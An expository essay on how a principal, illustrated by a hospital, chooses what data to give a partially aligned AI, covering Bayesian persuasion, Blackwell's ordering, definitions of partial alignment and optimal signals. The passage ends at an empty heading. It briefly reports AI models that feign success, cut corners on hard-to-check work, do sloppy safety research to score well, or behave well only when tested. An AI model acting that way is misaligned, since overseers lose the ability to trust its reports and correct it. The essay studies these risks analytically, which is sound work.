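# Partial alignment between an AI and its principal, and what the principal should let the AI know

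## The problem of choosing what an AI gets to know

An artificial intelligence system that acts for or advises someone may have goals that only partly match that person's. Researchers call such a system partially aligned, or partially misaligned. Whoever deploys one has to decide what it gets to know, which is difficult because the facts an AI needs to do its job well are often the same facts it would need to pursue goals that person doesn't share. Economists have long studied the human version of this problem in work on delegation and information design, and in the last few years some have applied the same tools to AI.

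A hospital might let an AI choose which patients receive a risky treatment. The hospital is the *principal*, meaning that its payoff counts as the goal and it decides which patient data the AI may use. The *state* is the unknown fact that the right action depends on, here whether the treatment would help or harm a given patient. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) uses simple payoffs. The hospital gets 1 when the AI treats a patient whom the treatment helps, −1 when it treats one whom the treatment harms, and 0 when it doesn't treat the patient. The AI has its own payoff, which may differ from the hospital's.

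Suppose the treatment would help 40 of every 100 patients and harm the other 60. With no further data, an AI's prior belief that treatment will help is 0.4. The hospital then adds a scan, which comes back positive for 35 of the 40 patients who would benefit and 15 of the 60 who would not. The chance of benefit is therefore 35 in 50, or 0.7, after a positive result and 5 in 50, or 0.1, after a negative one. The scan is a *signal*, a rule fixed in advance that determines what the AI sees in each state. The AI's beliefs after seeing the result, 0.7 and 0.1, are its *posteriors*. They average to the prior of 0.4, as posteriors always must. The hospital could also let the AI see everything (*full disclosure*, with posteriors of 0 and 1) or nothing (*no disclosure*, with a posterior of 0.4).

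### Persuasion by choice of evidence

*Information design* means choosing a signal so that someone else, acting on it in their own interest, does what the chooser prefers. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order) and must report the full outcome honestly.

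With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfectly revealing one, she convicts the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Because half of those 60 are guilty, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting them, and the model breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour, so she convicts them all. She convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent and knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

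No investigation can produce more than 60 convictions, because the judge convicts only when at least half of the people in a defendant's position are guilty, and only 30 people are guilty. She is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everybody, so the investigation has not helped her.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method is to work with posteriors instead of signals. This is possible because, for any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signal produces it. The sender can therefore plot its expected payoff against the other party's belief and see how much it would gain by splitting the prior into more extreme beliefs. The best attainable payoff is the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the plot. In the courtroom example, the plot is a step function, 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on. The concave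 curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

The hospital has the prosecutor's role and the AI has the judge's, because the hospital picks the evidence and the AI picks the action. The moral overtones of the prosecutor example do not carry over.

### What "more informative" means

The hospital's options for sharing data do not always fall on a single scale from least to most informative. David Blackwell, a statistician, worked out when one signal can be ranked above another. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* defines one signal as at least as informative as another if every Bayesian decision maker can do at least as well with the first, whatever the decision. Nobody could check infinitely many decisions one by one, but the condition holds exactly when someone with only the first signal could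 reproduce the second by adding random noise, which economists call garbling.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, showed that garbling never makes a signal more informative, and proved the converse for problems with two states. He also stated a third version, the one used most below, in which the more informative signal gives an average at least as high for every convex function of the posterior (a function whose graph bends upward, like a bowl). Sherman and Stein extended the equivalence to any number of states for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed the limit on outcomes.

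Full disclosure is at the top of this ordering and no disclosure is at the bottom, but many pairs of signals in between have no ranking. For example, a genetic test might prove benefit for some patients but never prove harm, while a blood test might prove harm for some but never prove benefit. A doctor who treats only when certain of benefit needs the genetic test, and one who treats unless certain of harm needs the blood test. Adding noise to either test's results cannot reproduce the other's, so neither test ranks above the other. A hospital that wants to give the AI less information therefore still has to choose which information to withhold.

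### Commitment

The prosecutor's 60 percent conviction rate depends on the assumption that he chooses the investigation before he knows how it will come out, and cannot hide or change the result. Without this commitment, he would report that the investigation implicated the defendant even when it cleared him. A judge who knew this would learn nothing from any report, would still put the probability of guilt at 0.3, and would acquit everyone.

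Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the commitment assumption with cases where something outside the model enforces it. American law requires prosecutors to hand over material evidence that favours the accused. Schools set grading policies before they see students' work, and medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone. They also show that allowing the sender to conceal results does not change the outcome, as long as any message it sends is verifiable. If the sender cannot commit at all, their solution still gives an upper bound on what it could gain by communicating.

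For the hospital, commitment is fairly natural. In a 2019 survey, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris distinguish a literal reading of information design, in which a real designer commits to an information structure, from a metaphorical one, in which the designer is only an analyst's device. The hospital is a literal designer because it decides which data fields feed the software, and the rule then applies to every patient. Letting staff look at a case before deciding whether to attach the scan would cause problems, because a capable AI would draw conclusions from a missing scan too. The basic model also assumes that the AI knows the rule and has no other source of information. Kamenica and Gentzkow extend the method to a receiver with private information, but some of the neater results no longer hold.

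### The two extremes

When the AI's goals are identical to the hospital's, or exactly opposed to them, a short derivation gives the best signal. We write μ for the posterior, v(a, ω) for the principal's payoff from action a in state ω, and V(μ) for the principal's expected payoff when an AI with belief μ takes its preferred action.

Suppose first that the two payoffs are identical. The AI then picks the action that is best for the principal, so

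V(μ) = max over a of Σ μ(ω) v(a, ω), summing over the states ω.

For any one action, the sum is linear in μ, and the maximum of several linear functions is convex. By Blackwell's result, a more informative signal never lowers the average of a convex function, so more information never hurts the principal. Full disclosure is optimal because it is the most informative signal.

If the AI's payoff is instead −v, it picks the action that is worst for the principal, so the maximum in the formula becomes a minimum. The minimum of linear functions is concave, so the inequality reverses. More information for the AI then never helps the principal and may hurt, so it is optimal for the principal to disclose nothing.

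An AI can always ignore extra data and act as it would have acted anyway, so it does something different only when that serves its goals better. The change therefore helps the hospital if the AI is aligned with it and harms the hospital if the AI is opposed.

With the numbers from above, the hospital's average payoff per patient comes out as follows.

| What the AI sees | AI shares the hospital's payoff | AI has the opposite payoff |
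| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | −0.2 |
| The scan | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Everything | 0.4 | −0.6 |

Each row sums to −0.2, the payoff from treating everybody, so data that raises the hospital's payoff with the aligned AI lowers it by the same amount with the opposed one. The top right entry also shows that the best signal need not lead to a good outcome. An opposed AI with no data still treats everyone and loses the hospital 0.2 per patient. A hospital that knew the AI was opposed would take back the decision, treat nobody and get 0.

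Both proofs assume that the AI uses its data competently. An ordinary prediction system can do worse with richer inputs because it overfits. Overfitting is a statistical problem and, as Fudenberg and Liang point out, is different from misalignment.

### How opposed is a misaligned AI likely to be?

Neither proof works between the extremes, because V can bend upward over some beliefs and downward over others. The courtroom is one such case, since the prosecutor and judge agree about the guilty but disagree about the innocent. The best signal there hides part of the truth, and it beats full disclosure by 30 percentage points and no disclosure by 60. How much attention such cases deserve depends partly on how many AIs one expects to be partially aligned.

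*Agenda*, an essay on building the means to trade with partially misaligned AIs, starts from the observation that most agents fall somewhere between sharing all our goals and being too hostile to cooperate with at all. Its mildest example is an AI persona that enjoys swearing at users. At present the persona's best option is to hide. Both sides would do better if it could have some opt-in rude blog posts and in return flag its own appearances and cooperate with safety measures. The essay admits that the example is silly, but the logic is sound. No change can benefit both sides when their payoffs are exact opposites, but some changes may when they aren't.

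The evidence from real systems is more limited, but it points the same way. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes models that try to appear successful and seem to put little effort into work that is very hard to check. That is bad, but it looks more like corner-cutting than sabotage. The central scenario in *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* involves a similar AI, which mostly wants to help but does sloppy safety research because of its drive to score well. The paper proposes giving the AI the score almost unconditionally, so that its wish to help has more influence on the work.

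The same essay contains what seems to me the best warning against reading too much into the size of the overlap. Suppose 90 percent of an AI's motivation takes few resources to satisfy, and the other 10 percent is ambitious and misaligned. Once the first part is satisfied, the ambitious part determines nearly everything the AI does, restrained mainly by the AI's fear of losing what it has.

Overlapping interests don't guarantee a bargain either. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* says a deal needs four things: gains for the AI, gains for us, a credible offer from the AI and a credible offer from us. It argues that these roughly multiply, so there is no deal if any of them is zero (its author thinks zeros are rare). Conversely, a bargain may be possible with very little overlap. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AIs to prefer, say, a sure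 $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Such an AI, even if misaligned, would often take a modest payment over a small chance of successful rebellion. All these proposals work by changing incentives. Information design changes beliefs instead, but it too can benefit both sides only if their interests are not exactly opposed.

The cautious view is that a principal should not rely on guesses about a misaligned AI's goals. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study a decision maker who consults an adviser that is truthful with a known probability. They note that misalignment could take several forms, with unclear implications for the decision. Their decision maker therefore assumes nothing about the form and picks the rule with the highest guaranteed payoff, calculated as if a misaligned adviser were trying to do as much damage as possible. This approach doesn't require believing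 that misaligned AIs are malicious, because a guarantee that holds against the most harmful behaviour also holds against sloppy or half-hearted behaviour.

So the two camps can agree on the facts and still give a hospital different advice. The first is probably right that total opposition is rare, but "partly misaligned" covers such a wide range of AIs that the hospital can't tell from that description alone which data to withhold. The second gives usable instructions, but in the table, a hospital that withholds everything out of caution gives up 0.4 per patient if the AI was aligned with it. Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how much the hospital could have gained from partly misaligned AIs and how reliably it can tell them apart.

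### Informing an AI and listening to one

In the hospital example, the principal controls what information the AI receives and worries about how the AI will act on it. In Dworczak and Smolin's problem, the AI has the information and advises the principal, who acts and worries about whether to believe the AI's report. They draw this contrast with Fudenberg and Liang's work, which studies which data to reveal to the AI. Dworczak and Smolin study how to combine the AI's report with private information that the decision maker would never want to disclose to it.

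A principal who only listens to an AI can ignore it, and so never has to do worse than they would have done alone. A hospital that has handed the decision to the AI has no such guarantee, as the −0.2 in the table shows, unless it also limits what the AI may do.

Fudenberg and Liang's June 2026 paper allows only for an AI that is completely aligned with its principal or completely opposed to it. For an AI that acts, the trade-off between best-case and worst-case payoffs is then a straight line. The paper leaves open whether that line would curve if the AI instead pursued a weighted mix of the principal's payoff and some other goal.

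## Ways to define partial alignment

A weighted mix is the simplest description of an AI that is neither aligned nor opposed, but there are at least five others. They come from different fields and can give different results for the same system. An AI that is half aligned by one definition may be nearly harmless, or it may destroy most of what the principal values.

### A weighted sum of two goals

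Write u for the principal's payoff and w for some other goal. The AI maximises

λu + (1 − λ)w,

where the *alignment weight* λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the AI shares the principal's payoff, and at λ = 0 it cares only about w.

In the hospital example, u is the same payoff as before (1, −1 or 0 per patient). Let w be revenue in thousands of dollars, and suppose each treatment brings in $1,000, so that w is 1 whenever the AI treats. If the AI believes that treatment will help with probability μ, the hospital's expected payoff from treating is 2μ − 1, and the AI's is

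λ(2μ − 1) + (1 − λ).

The AI treats when this is at least zero, or equivalently when μ ≥ 1 − 1/(2λ). A fully aligned AI (λ = 1) treats when the probability μ is at least 0.5. At λ = 0.8 the threshold falls to 0.375, and at λ = 0.5 or below the AI treats everyone.

How much the extra weight on revenue hurts the hospital depends on the data the AI has. With no data, the AI with λ = 0.8 assigns each patient a 0.4 chance of benefiting, which is above its threshold, so it treats everybody and the hospital averages −0.2 per patient. With the scan, it assigns a chance of 0.7 after a positive result and 0.1 after a negative one. It then treats only the patients with a positive result, as a fully aligned AI would, and the hospital averages 0.2 per patient.

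The formula is useful only to a principal who knows w. If the AI had cared about saving money instead of earning it, each treatment would have lowered w by 1, and the same λ of 0.8 would have raised the AI's threshold to 0.625.

### Why the second goal can't be the opposite of the first

An obvious way to get a scale from full alignment to full opposition is to set w = −u. But then

λu + (1 − λ)(−u) = λu − (1 − λ)u = (2λ − 1)u.

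Multiplying a payoff by a positive number doesn't change which action is best, so the AI's choices depend only on whether λ is above, below or equal to 1/2. An AI with λ = 0.51 maximises 0.02u and makes the same choices as one with λ = 1, while an AI with λ = 0.49 maximises −0.02u and makes the same choices as one that is fully opposed. At λ = 1/2 the payoff is always zero, so the AI has no preferences.

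The size of the factor 2λ − 1 would matter if the AI's payoff also included something else. For example, a small reward might easily sway an AI that maximises 0.02u. That reward would be a third goal, alongside u and −u. Partial alignment requires a w that ranks outcomes differently from both u and −u, as revenue does.

### The weight depends on the units

Now suppose the hospital starts recording revenue in hundreds of dollars, so that each treatment adds 10 to w instead of 1. The AI still treats the same patients, but describing it correctly now requires the weights on u and w to be in the ratio 40 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. This raises λ from 0.8 to 40/41, or about 0.98. The AI now looks 98 percent aligned instead of 80 percent, although only the unit of revenue has changed.

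The switch at λ = 1/2 also depends on the units. If w is −10u instead of −u, the switch moves to λ = 10/11. So λ is meaningful only once u and w are on a common scale, and a claim such as "closer alignment helps" is meaningful only if w and its units stay fixed while λ changes.

One remedy is to state an exchange rate. In either set of units, this AI gives up one unit of the hospital's payoff (the value of one successful treatment) for $4,000 of revenue. Another is to report what the AI does, which here is to treat when the probability is at least 0.375. A third is to divide each payoff by the gap between its best and worst attainable values before mixing them. This gives a definite λ, but one that depends on the list of possible outcomes. If the hospital added one very lucrative treatment to the AI's options, the range of w would widen and λ would change, even though the AI's preferences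 had not.

### A different preferred action

Many decisions are about how much to do, and then misalignment can show up as a gap between the amount the principal wants and the amount the AI wants. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, use this approach in most of their examples. The state θ is the right action. If the AI takes action a, the payoffs are

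−(a − θ)² for the principal and −(a − θ − b)² for the AI.

The principal wants the action a to equal θ, and the AI wants it to equal θ + b. If θ is the right dose of a drug in milligrams and b is 2, the AI always wants to give 2 mg too much.

An AI that is unsure of θ picks its average estimate plus b. The principal's expected loss is then the variance remaining in the AI's belief plus b², which is 4 in this example. Better data reduces the variance but does not change b², so the principal should give an AI with a constant bias all the available data.

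The gap can also vary with the state. In a simple version, the AI prefers the dose sθ + c, where the *target slope* s is how far the AI's preferred action moves when the principal's moves by one unit. This slope determines whether more data helps. A slope of 1 gives the constant bias again. With s = 0.5 and c = 0, the AI gives 2 mg to a patient who needs 4 and 4 mg to one who needs 8, so it underdoses the sickest patients most. With s = 0 it gives everyone the same dose, and with a negative slope it gives less to patients who need more.

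This definition overlaps with the weighted sum. Suppose w is −(a − t)², where t is a dose the AI favours for some other reason, such as cost. The AI that maximises λu + (1 − λ)w then chooses

a = λθ + (1 − λ)t.

If t is a fixed dose, the slope equals λ. If t is always 10 mg above the right dose, the AI has a constant bias of 10(1 − λ) mg. The slope matches the weight only when u and w penalise errors equally. If w penalises them ten times as heavily as u, an AI with λ = 0.5 has a slope of 1/11. The slope and the bias are safer to work with than λ because multiplying the AI's whole payoff by ten changes neither of them. A principal can also estimate both by comparing doses given with doses needed.

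The approach needs actions with a natural distance between them, which "treat" and "don't treat" lack. It also specifies only which dose the AI prefers, not how far the AI would go to get it. Bergemann and colleagues call their setting "certainly oversimplified" and chose it because the right action depends on the circumstances and larger mistakes are worse. They also allow the principal to be unsure of b.

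### A probability of full alignment

So far the principal has known what the AI wants. Suppose instead that the AI is fully aligned with probability α and misaligned otherwise, and that the principal cannot tell which. If a given design would earn the principal V₁ with the aligned AI and V₀ with the misaligned one, its expected payoff is

αV₁ + (1 − α)V₀.

Partial alignment can mean that the AI is aligned with probability α and opposed otherwise. If the hospital shares everything, it earns 0.4 when the AI is aligned and −0.6 when it is opposed, so its expected payoff is α − 0.6, or 0.3 at α = 0.9. Dworczak and Smolin's adviser, who is truthful with a known probability, fits this description.

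A weight of 1/2 leads to very different behaviour from a probability of 1/2. Suppose a patient needs 8 mg and a rival goal favours 2 mg.

- The AI with λ = 1/2 gives 5 mg. It is 3 mg short and the principal loses 9.
- The AI with α = 1/2 gives either 8 mg or 2 mg. The principal loses either 0 or 36, which averages 18.

The average dose is 5 mg in both cases, but the principal's expected loss is twice as large with the probability as with the weight. In general, if the best doses under the two goals differ by D, the expected loss is (1 − λ)²D² for the weight and (1 − α)D² for the probability. When λ = α, these losses are equal only at 0 and 1.

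Using the AI for more patients doesn't average out the risk. If the hospital uses it for 100 patients who all need 8 mg, the AI with α = 1/2 gets either all 100 right or all 100 wrong, because the uncertainty is about the AI rather than each case. The two kinds of partial alignment also have different remedies. A principal who knows λ and the rival dose can calculate from the AI's 5 mg that the right dose is 8 mg, provided that the AI doesn't anticipate the correction. No such formula exists for the AI with α = 1/2, but a single case in which the right dose later becomes known would show which AI the hospital has.

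α is a probability, so it has no units to worry about. The difficulty is estimating it, since an AI that behaves well in testing might be aligned or might only be behaving well because it is being tested. The principal also has to decide what the misaligned AI would do. The rival goal above favours 2 mg, but an AI that wanted to do as much damage as possible on a scale from 0 to 10 mg would give 0 mg, for a loss of 64.

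Fudenberg and Liang consider the same two kinds of AI but don't assign them probabilities. Their designer maximises η times the worst-case payoff plus 1 − η times the best-case payoff, where η measures the designer's caution. This formula resembles the expected payoff above, with η in place of 1 − α, but in its worst case both the AI's goals and the facts about patients turn out as badly as possible.

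### An objective with something missing

An AI can do harm even without a rival goal if its objective covers only some of the things the principal values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes each state of the world, s, by L attributes. The principal's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so the state must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The AI maximises a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L.

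Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The designers include only the first two in the proxy because those are easier to measure. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. As the AI moves resources evenly into revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, with all four attributes at 5. It then falls to about 14, with diversity and well-being at 0. A company that watched only while utility was rising would conclude that the proxy was working.

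As long as an omitted attribute is above its floor, the AI can lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that its objective includes. So if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor.

That may or may not be a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it eventually is one, for any proxy that leaves something out, under two conditions:

- For every level of utility, the set of feasible states that are at least that good is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
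- At least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low floor.

The recommender example doesn't show the full effect, because with a sum of squares, pushing an attribute below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them. A better example has two attributes, x and y, with x + y ≤ 0. The principal's utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, but the AI is rewarded only for x. As the AI raises x from −1 and y falls from 1, utility first rises from about −3.1 to its maximum of −2, at x = y = 0. It then falls to about −148 at x = 5 and y = −5, and to about −22,000 at x = 10 and y = −10.

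"Without limit" means that for any level of utility, there is a floor low enough that the AI will eventually push utility to that level or below. For any particular floor, the damage is limited. The result holds for every optimisation method and every proxy that is continuous and increasing in the attributes it includes, so a cleverer formula or algorithm doesn't help. If the first condition fails, the result doesn't hold for some proxies. Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy that condition if utility and resource costs are both sums over separate attributes, the benefit per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, and the marginal cost never gets close to zero.

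The principal can avoid this problem in two ways. If the AI must leave the omitted attributes unchanged, every gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. If the principal can keep replacing the proxy, and the AI works slowly and doesn't waste resources, the principal can improve the outcome step by step by always rewarding the attributes that matter most at the margin. Combining the two methods reaches the best feasible state. The first method is difficult because the AI has to leave unchanged a large number of things that nobody has listed.

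This definition shows that λ can be a poor measure of harm. If A, B, C and D are the four attributes in the recommender example, in the order above, then the proxy A + B equals half of the principal's utility, A + B + C + D, plus half of A + B − C − D. The recommender therefore has an alignment weight of 1/2 by the first definition, but that weight doesn't show how far diversity and well-being will fall. However, the model contains no unknown state, so it isn't enough on its own to determine what data to share.

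### Common interest and conflict

Game theory has a way of separating what two parties agree on from what they are fighting over. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, start from a table of payoffs for each player, A for the first and B for the second, and write

(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

Every two-player game splits in exactly one way into a part where both players get the same payoff and a part where one player's gain is the other's loss.

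The same arithmetic works for the hospital and an AI that cares only about revenue. When treatment helps the patient, both get 1. When it harms the patient, the hospital gets −1 and the AI gets 1. The common part is 1 each for treating a patient who benefits, and the conflict part is −1 for the hospital and 1 for the AI for treating a patient who is harmed. Both parts are 0 in all other cases. Unlike a single number such as λ, the split shows that the hospital and the AI conflict only over treating patients who would be harmed.

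Kalai and Kalai use it to work out a fair deal between players who can pay each other. In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. If they choose the same place, they split the customers equally. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. Without a deal, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. If vendor 2 goes to the airport instead, they earn $600 and $80. The best common payoff is half of that $680 total, or $340 each. The conflict part adds $100 to vendor 1's payoff and subtracts $100 from vendor 2's, so the deal gives them $440 and $240. Vendor 1 keeps the beach and pays vendor 2 $160 to go to the airport.

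This relies on payoffs in a common currency. *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games* (Demuynck, Seel and Tran, 2022) considers a version of the game from *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) with all of vendor 1's payoffs divided by six. The deal becomes 95 for vendor 1 and 145 for vendor 2, and vendor 2 now gets the beach and pays vendor 1 to stay away. If the payoffs are in dollars, the new deal is correct because the game has changed and vendor 1 really does earn less per customer. If the payoffs only record each party's preferences, the deal has reversed even though nothing about the parties has changed. For an AI, it is often unclear what the common currency would be.

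Demuynck and colleagues also subtract each player's average payoff and then turn the split into an index from 0 for pure common interest to 1 for pure conflict. The vendor game scores 0.514. The index has the same weakness as λ. If an AI's payoff is exactly ten times the principal's, the two agree about everything, but the index is 0.40 instead of 0.

### Distances between reward functions

Machine learning researchers face a practical version of the problem because they often train a system on a *reward function* estimated from human judgements. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each step the system takes. The researchers want to know how far the estimate is from the true reward function, and what harm optimising the estimate could do.

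Comparing the numbers in two reward functions directly doesn't work as a measure of how well their preferences align. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward function by a large positive constant changes its numbers without changing the preferences it represents. They also point out that a reward function with values close to zero is numerically almost identical to its negative, even though the two represent opposite preferences.

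Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a measure called EPIC. It first strips out *potential shaping*, which means bonuses for reaching intermediate states that cancel out over a whole run and so don't affect which behaviour is best. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two reward functions over a chosen spread of situations, and converts it to a distance:

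√((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for none and 1 for perfect negative correlation.

If the principal values three outcomes at 2, 1 and 0 and the AI values them at 2, 0 and 1, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5. Multiplying the AI's values by ten changes neither. Both parties like the first outcome best, so a test in which it is available reveals no problem. Gleave and colleagues use the same pattern of preferences to show that such tests are weak. If the first outcome stops being available after deployment, the AI chooses the one the principal likes least.

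They also prove a guarantee about *regret*, the amount the principal loses because the AI optimises the wrong reward. The regret is at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ the overall size of the principal's reward function, γ the rate at which future rewards count for less, and K a measure of how poorly the chosen situations cover those the AI will actually meet. Regret thus goes to zero as the distance does, even in environments that nobody has tested. At moderate distances the guarantee is weak. For 32 states and 4 actions, K can be as large as 4,096 if the comparison weights all situations equally.

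STARC, an alternative to EPIC from Skalse and colleagues, removes a wider class of differences that don't affect preferences in a given environment, rescales both reward functions to a standard size and then measures the distance between them. The distance is 0 exactly when both functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order. If the AI switches to a way of behaving it prefers, the principal's loss, as a share of the most the principal could gain or lose, is at most a constant times the distance. There is also a lower bound, so a large distance means that some switch the AI would accept causes the principal a large loss. EPIC provides neither bound when loss is measured this way. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, STARC's correlation with actual regret was 0.86, against 0.78 for EPIC.

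STARC's upper bound applies to any pair of behaviours, not just the best one for each reward function. This is useful to a principal who withholds data, because an AI with less data has fewer behaviours to choose from, and the bound still limits how much worse its choice can be than the best of those that remain.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that almost all pairs of reward functions are close to orthogonal, neither similar nor opposed. This gives some support to the view that total opposition is rare, but only if goals are roughly random. Training doesn't choose goals at random.

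The main drawback of using a distance to decide what an AI should know is that it has no direction. If the comparison weights patients who would benefit and patients who would not equally, the AI that likes revenue and starts treating at a probability of 0.375 is exactly as far from the hospital's payoff as the AI that likes saving money and starts treating at 0.625. But the first treats too readily and the second not readily enough, so the same data can affect them quite differently.

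The table compares the definitions. The units column shows the effect of multiplying the AI's payoff, or the rival goal w in the first row, by a positive constant.

| Definition | What the principal knows | What varies | Do units matter? | AI failure it describes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum, λu + (1 − λ)w | The rival goal w and its weight | The weight λ | Yes | Trading the principal's benefit against something else, such as revenue or a test score |
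| Different preferred action, θ + b or sθ + c | The bias or slope, or at least its likely range | b, or s and c | No | Consistently doing too much or too little, or responding too weakly to need |
| Probability of full alignment, α | The odds, but not which AI it has | α | No | Hidden misalignment in an AI that behaves well when tested |
| Omitted attributes, J of L | That the proxy is incomplete | Which attributes the proxy leaves out, and how far they can fall | No | Damage to things that nobody measured |
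| Common interest plus conflict | Both parties' payoffs in a common currency | The size and location of the conflict | Yes | Conflict with an AI that might accept a deal |
| Distance between reward functions | Both reward functions, or good samples of them | The distance, from 0 to 1 for EPIC | No | A learned objective that is slightly wrong and fails when circumstances change |

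## The best signal when the AI prefers a different action in each state

The definition based on preferred actions leads most directly to a rule about what data to give the AI. The AI again chooses a dose a for each patient. The state, now written ω, is the dose the patient needs, and ρ(ω) is the dose the AI prefers, which we call its *target*. The hospital's loss is (a − ω)² and the AI's loss is (a − ρ(ω))². As before, the hospital commits to a signal about ω.

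Rehák and Senkov (2021), in *Form of Preference Misalignment Linked to State-Pooling Structure in Bayesian Persuasion*, solve this model for targets of many shapes. They point out that the party who acts may care about a different fact than the principal does. For example, if the AI cares about the most profitable dose, ρ(ω) is the most profitable dose averaged over patients who need ω.

### Straight-line targets

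For the linear target ρ(ω) = sω + c, where s is the target slope, we can derive the value of a signal to the hospital in four steps.

1. An AI with belief μ minimises its expected squared loss by giving the average of its target. If m is the average need under μ, it gives sm + c.
2. The hospital's expected loss at that belief is the variance of ω that remains, plus the squared gap between the dose and m, which is ((s − 1)m + c)².
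3. Now average over the signal's possible results. The remaining variance averages Var(ω) − Var(m), because whatever the AI learns about ω shows up as movement in m. The squared gap averages (s − 1)²Var(m) + ((s − 1)m₀ + c)², where m₀ is the average need before any data.
4. Adding these gives an expected loss of Var(ω) + ((s − 1)m₀ + c)² − [1 − (s − 1)²]Var(m).

Only the last term depends on the signal. With no disclosure m never moves and the term is zero, so the hospital's gain from a signal, compared with disclosing nothing, is

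s(2 − s) Var(m).

The variance of m is highest under full disclosure, when it equals Var(ω). Full disclosure is therefore optimal when s is between 0 and 2, and no disclosure is optimal when s is below 0 or above 2. When s is exactly 0 or 2, every signal is equally good.

In the table, half the patients need 4 mg and half need 8 mg, so Var(ω) is 4. For each slope, c is set so that an AI without data gives everyone 6 mg, which results in a loss of 4.

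| Slope s | Dose if the patient needs 4 mg | Dose if the patient needs 8 mg | Loss with full data | Gain from full data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 8 | 4 | 16 | −12 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 12 | 16 | −12 |

Data can do harm in two ways here. If the slope is negative, the hospital and the AI disagree about which patient should get more, which Rehák and Senkov call misalignment in order. If the slope is above 2, they agree about which patient should get more but the AI overreacts, which is misalignment in magnitude. The limit is 2 because at that slope the AI corrects each dose by twice the right amount, so an error of 2 mg becomes an equal error in the other direction.

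Kamenica and Gentzkow solve a similar example that can be used to check this result. A lobbyist commissions a study to influence a politician. The politician wants the policy ω, and the lobbyist wants kω + (1 − k)ω*, where ω* is a policy that the industry favours. The lobbyist should pay for a fully revealing study if k is above 1/2 and for no study if k is below 1/2. The lobbyist has the hospital's role and the politician has the AI's. When the lobbyist's preferred policy moves by k, the politician's moves by 1, so the slope is 1/k, which is below 2 exactly when k is above 1/2. Kamenica and Gentzkow's formula gives a gain of 2k − 1 times the variance of the politician's estimate of ω, and s(2 − s)Var(m) reduces to the same expression.

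### Bias and agreement

The constant c, like the constant bias b earlier, appears only in a term that no signal can change, so it does not affect the best signal. This holds for targets of any shape. Adding b to every preferred dose raises the expected loss by b² plus 2b times the average of ρ(ω) − ω, and that average is the same under every signal. Rehák and Senkov compare the bias to a sunk cost. The result depends on the hospital's commitment to an honest signal. A constant bias matters a lot when one party instead makes claims that the other cannot verify.

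The bias may still be a good reason not to use the AI. An AI that gives every patient 20 mg too much causes a loss of 400 per patient even with full data, whereas the hospital would lose only 4 per patient by giving everyone 6 mg itself.

The hospital can also do better by hiding the states in which it and the AI agree. Rehák and Senkov give an example, restated here in terms of doses. Half the patients need 4 mg, and the AI wants to give them 4 mg. The other half need 8 mg, and the AI wants to give them nothing. With full data the hospital loses 0 on the first group and 64 on the second, or 32 on average. With no data the AI gives everyone 2 mg, and the average loss is 20. If the hospital identified the patients who need 4 mg, the AI would infer that the others need 8 mg and give them nothing. The result depends on the slope of the AI's preferred dose between the two states, which is −1.

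### Targets that bend

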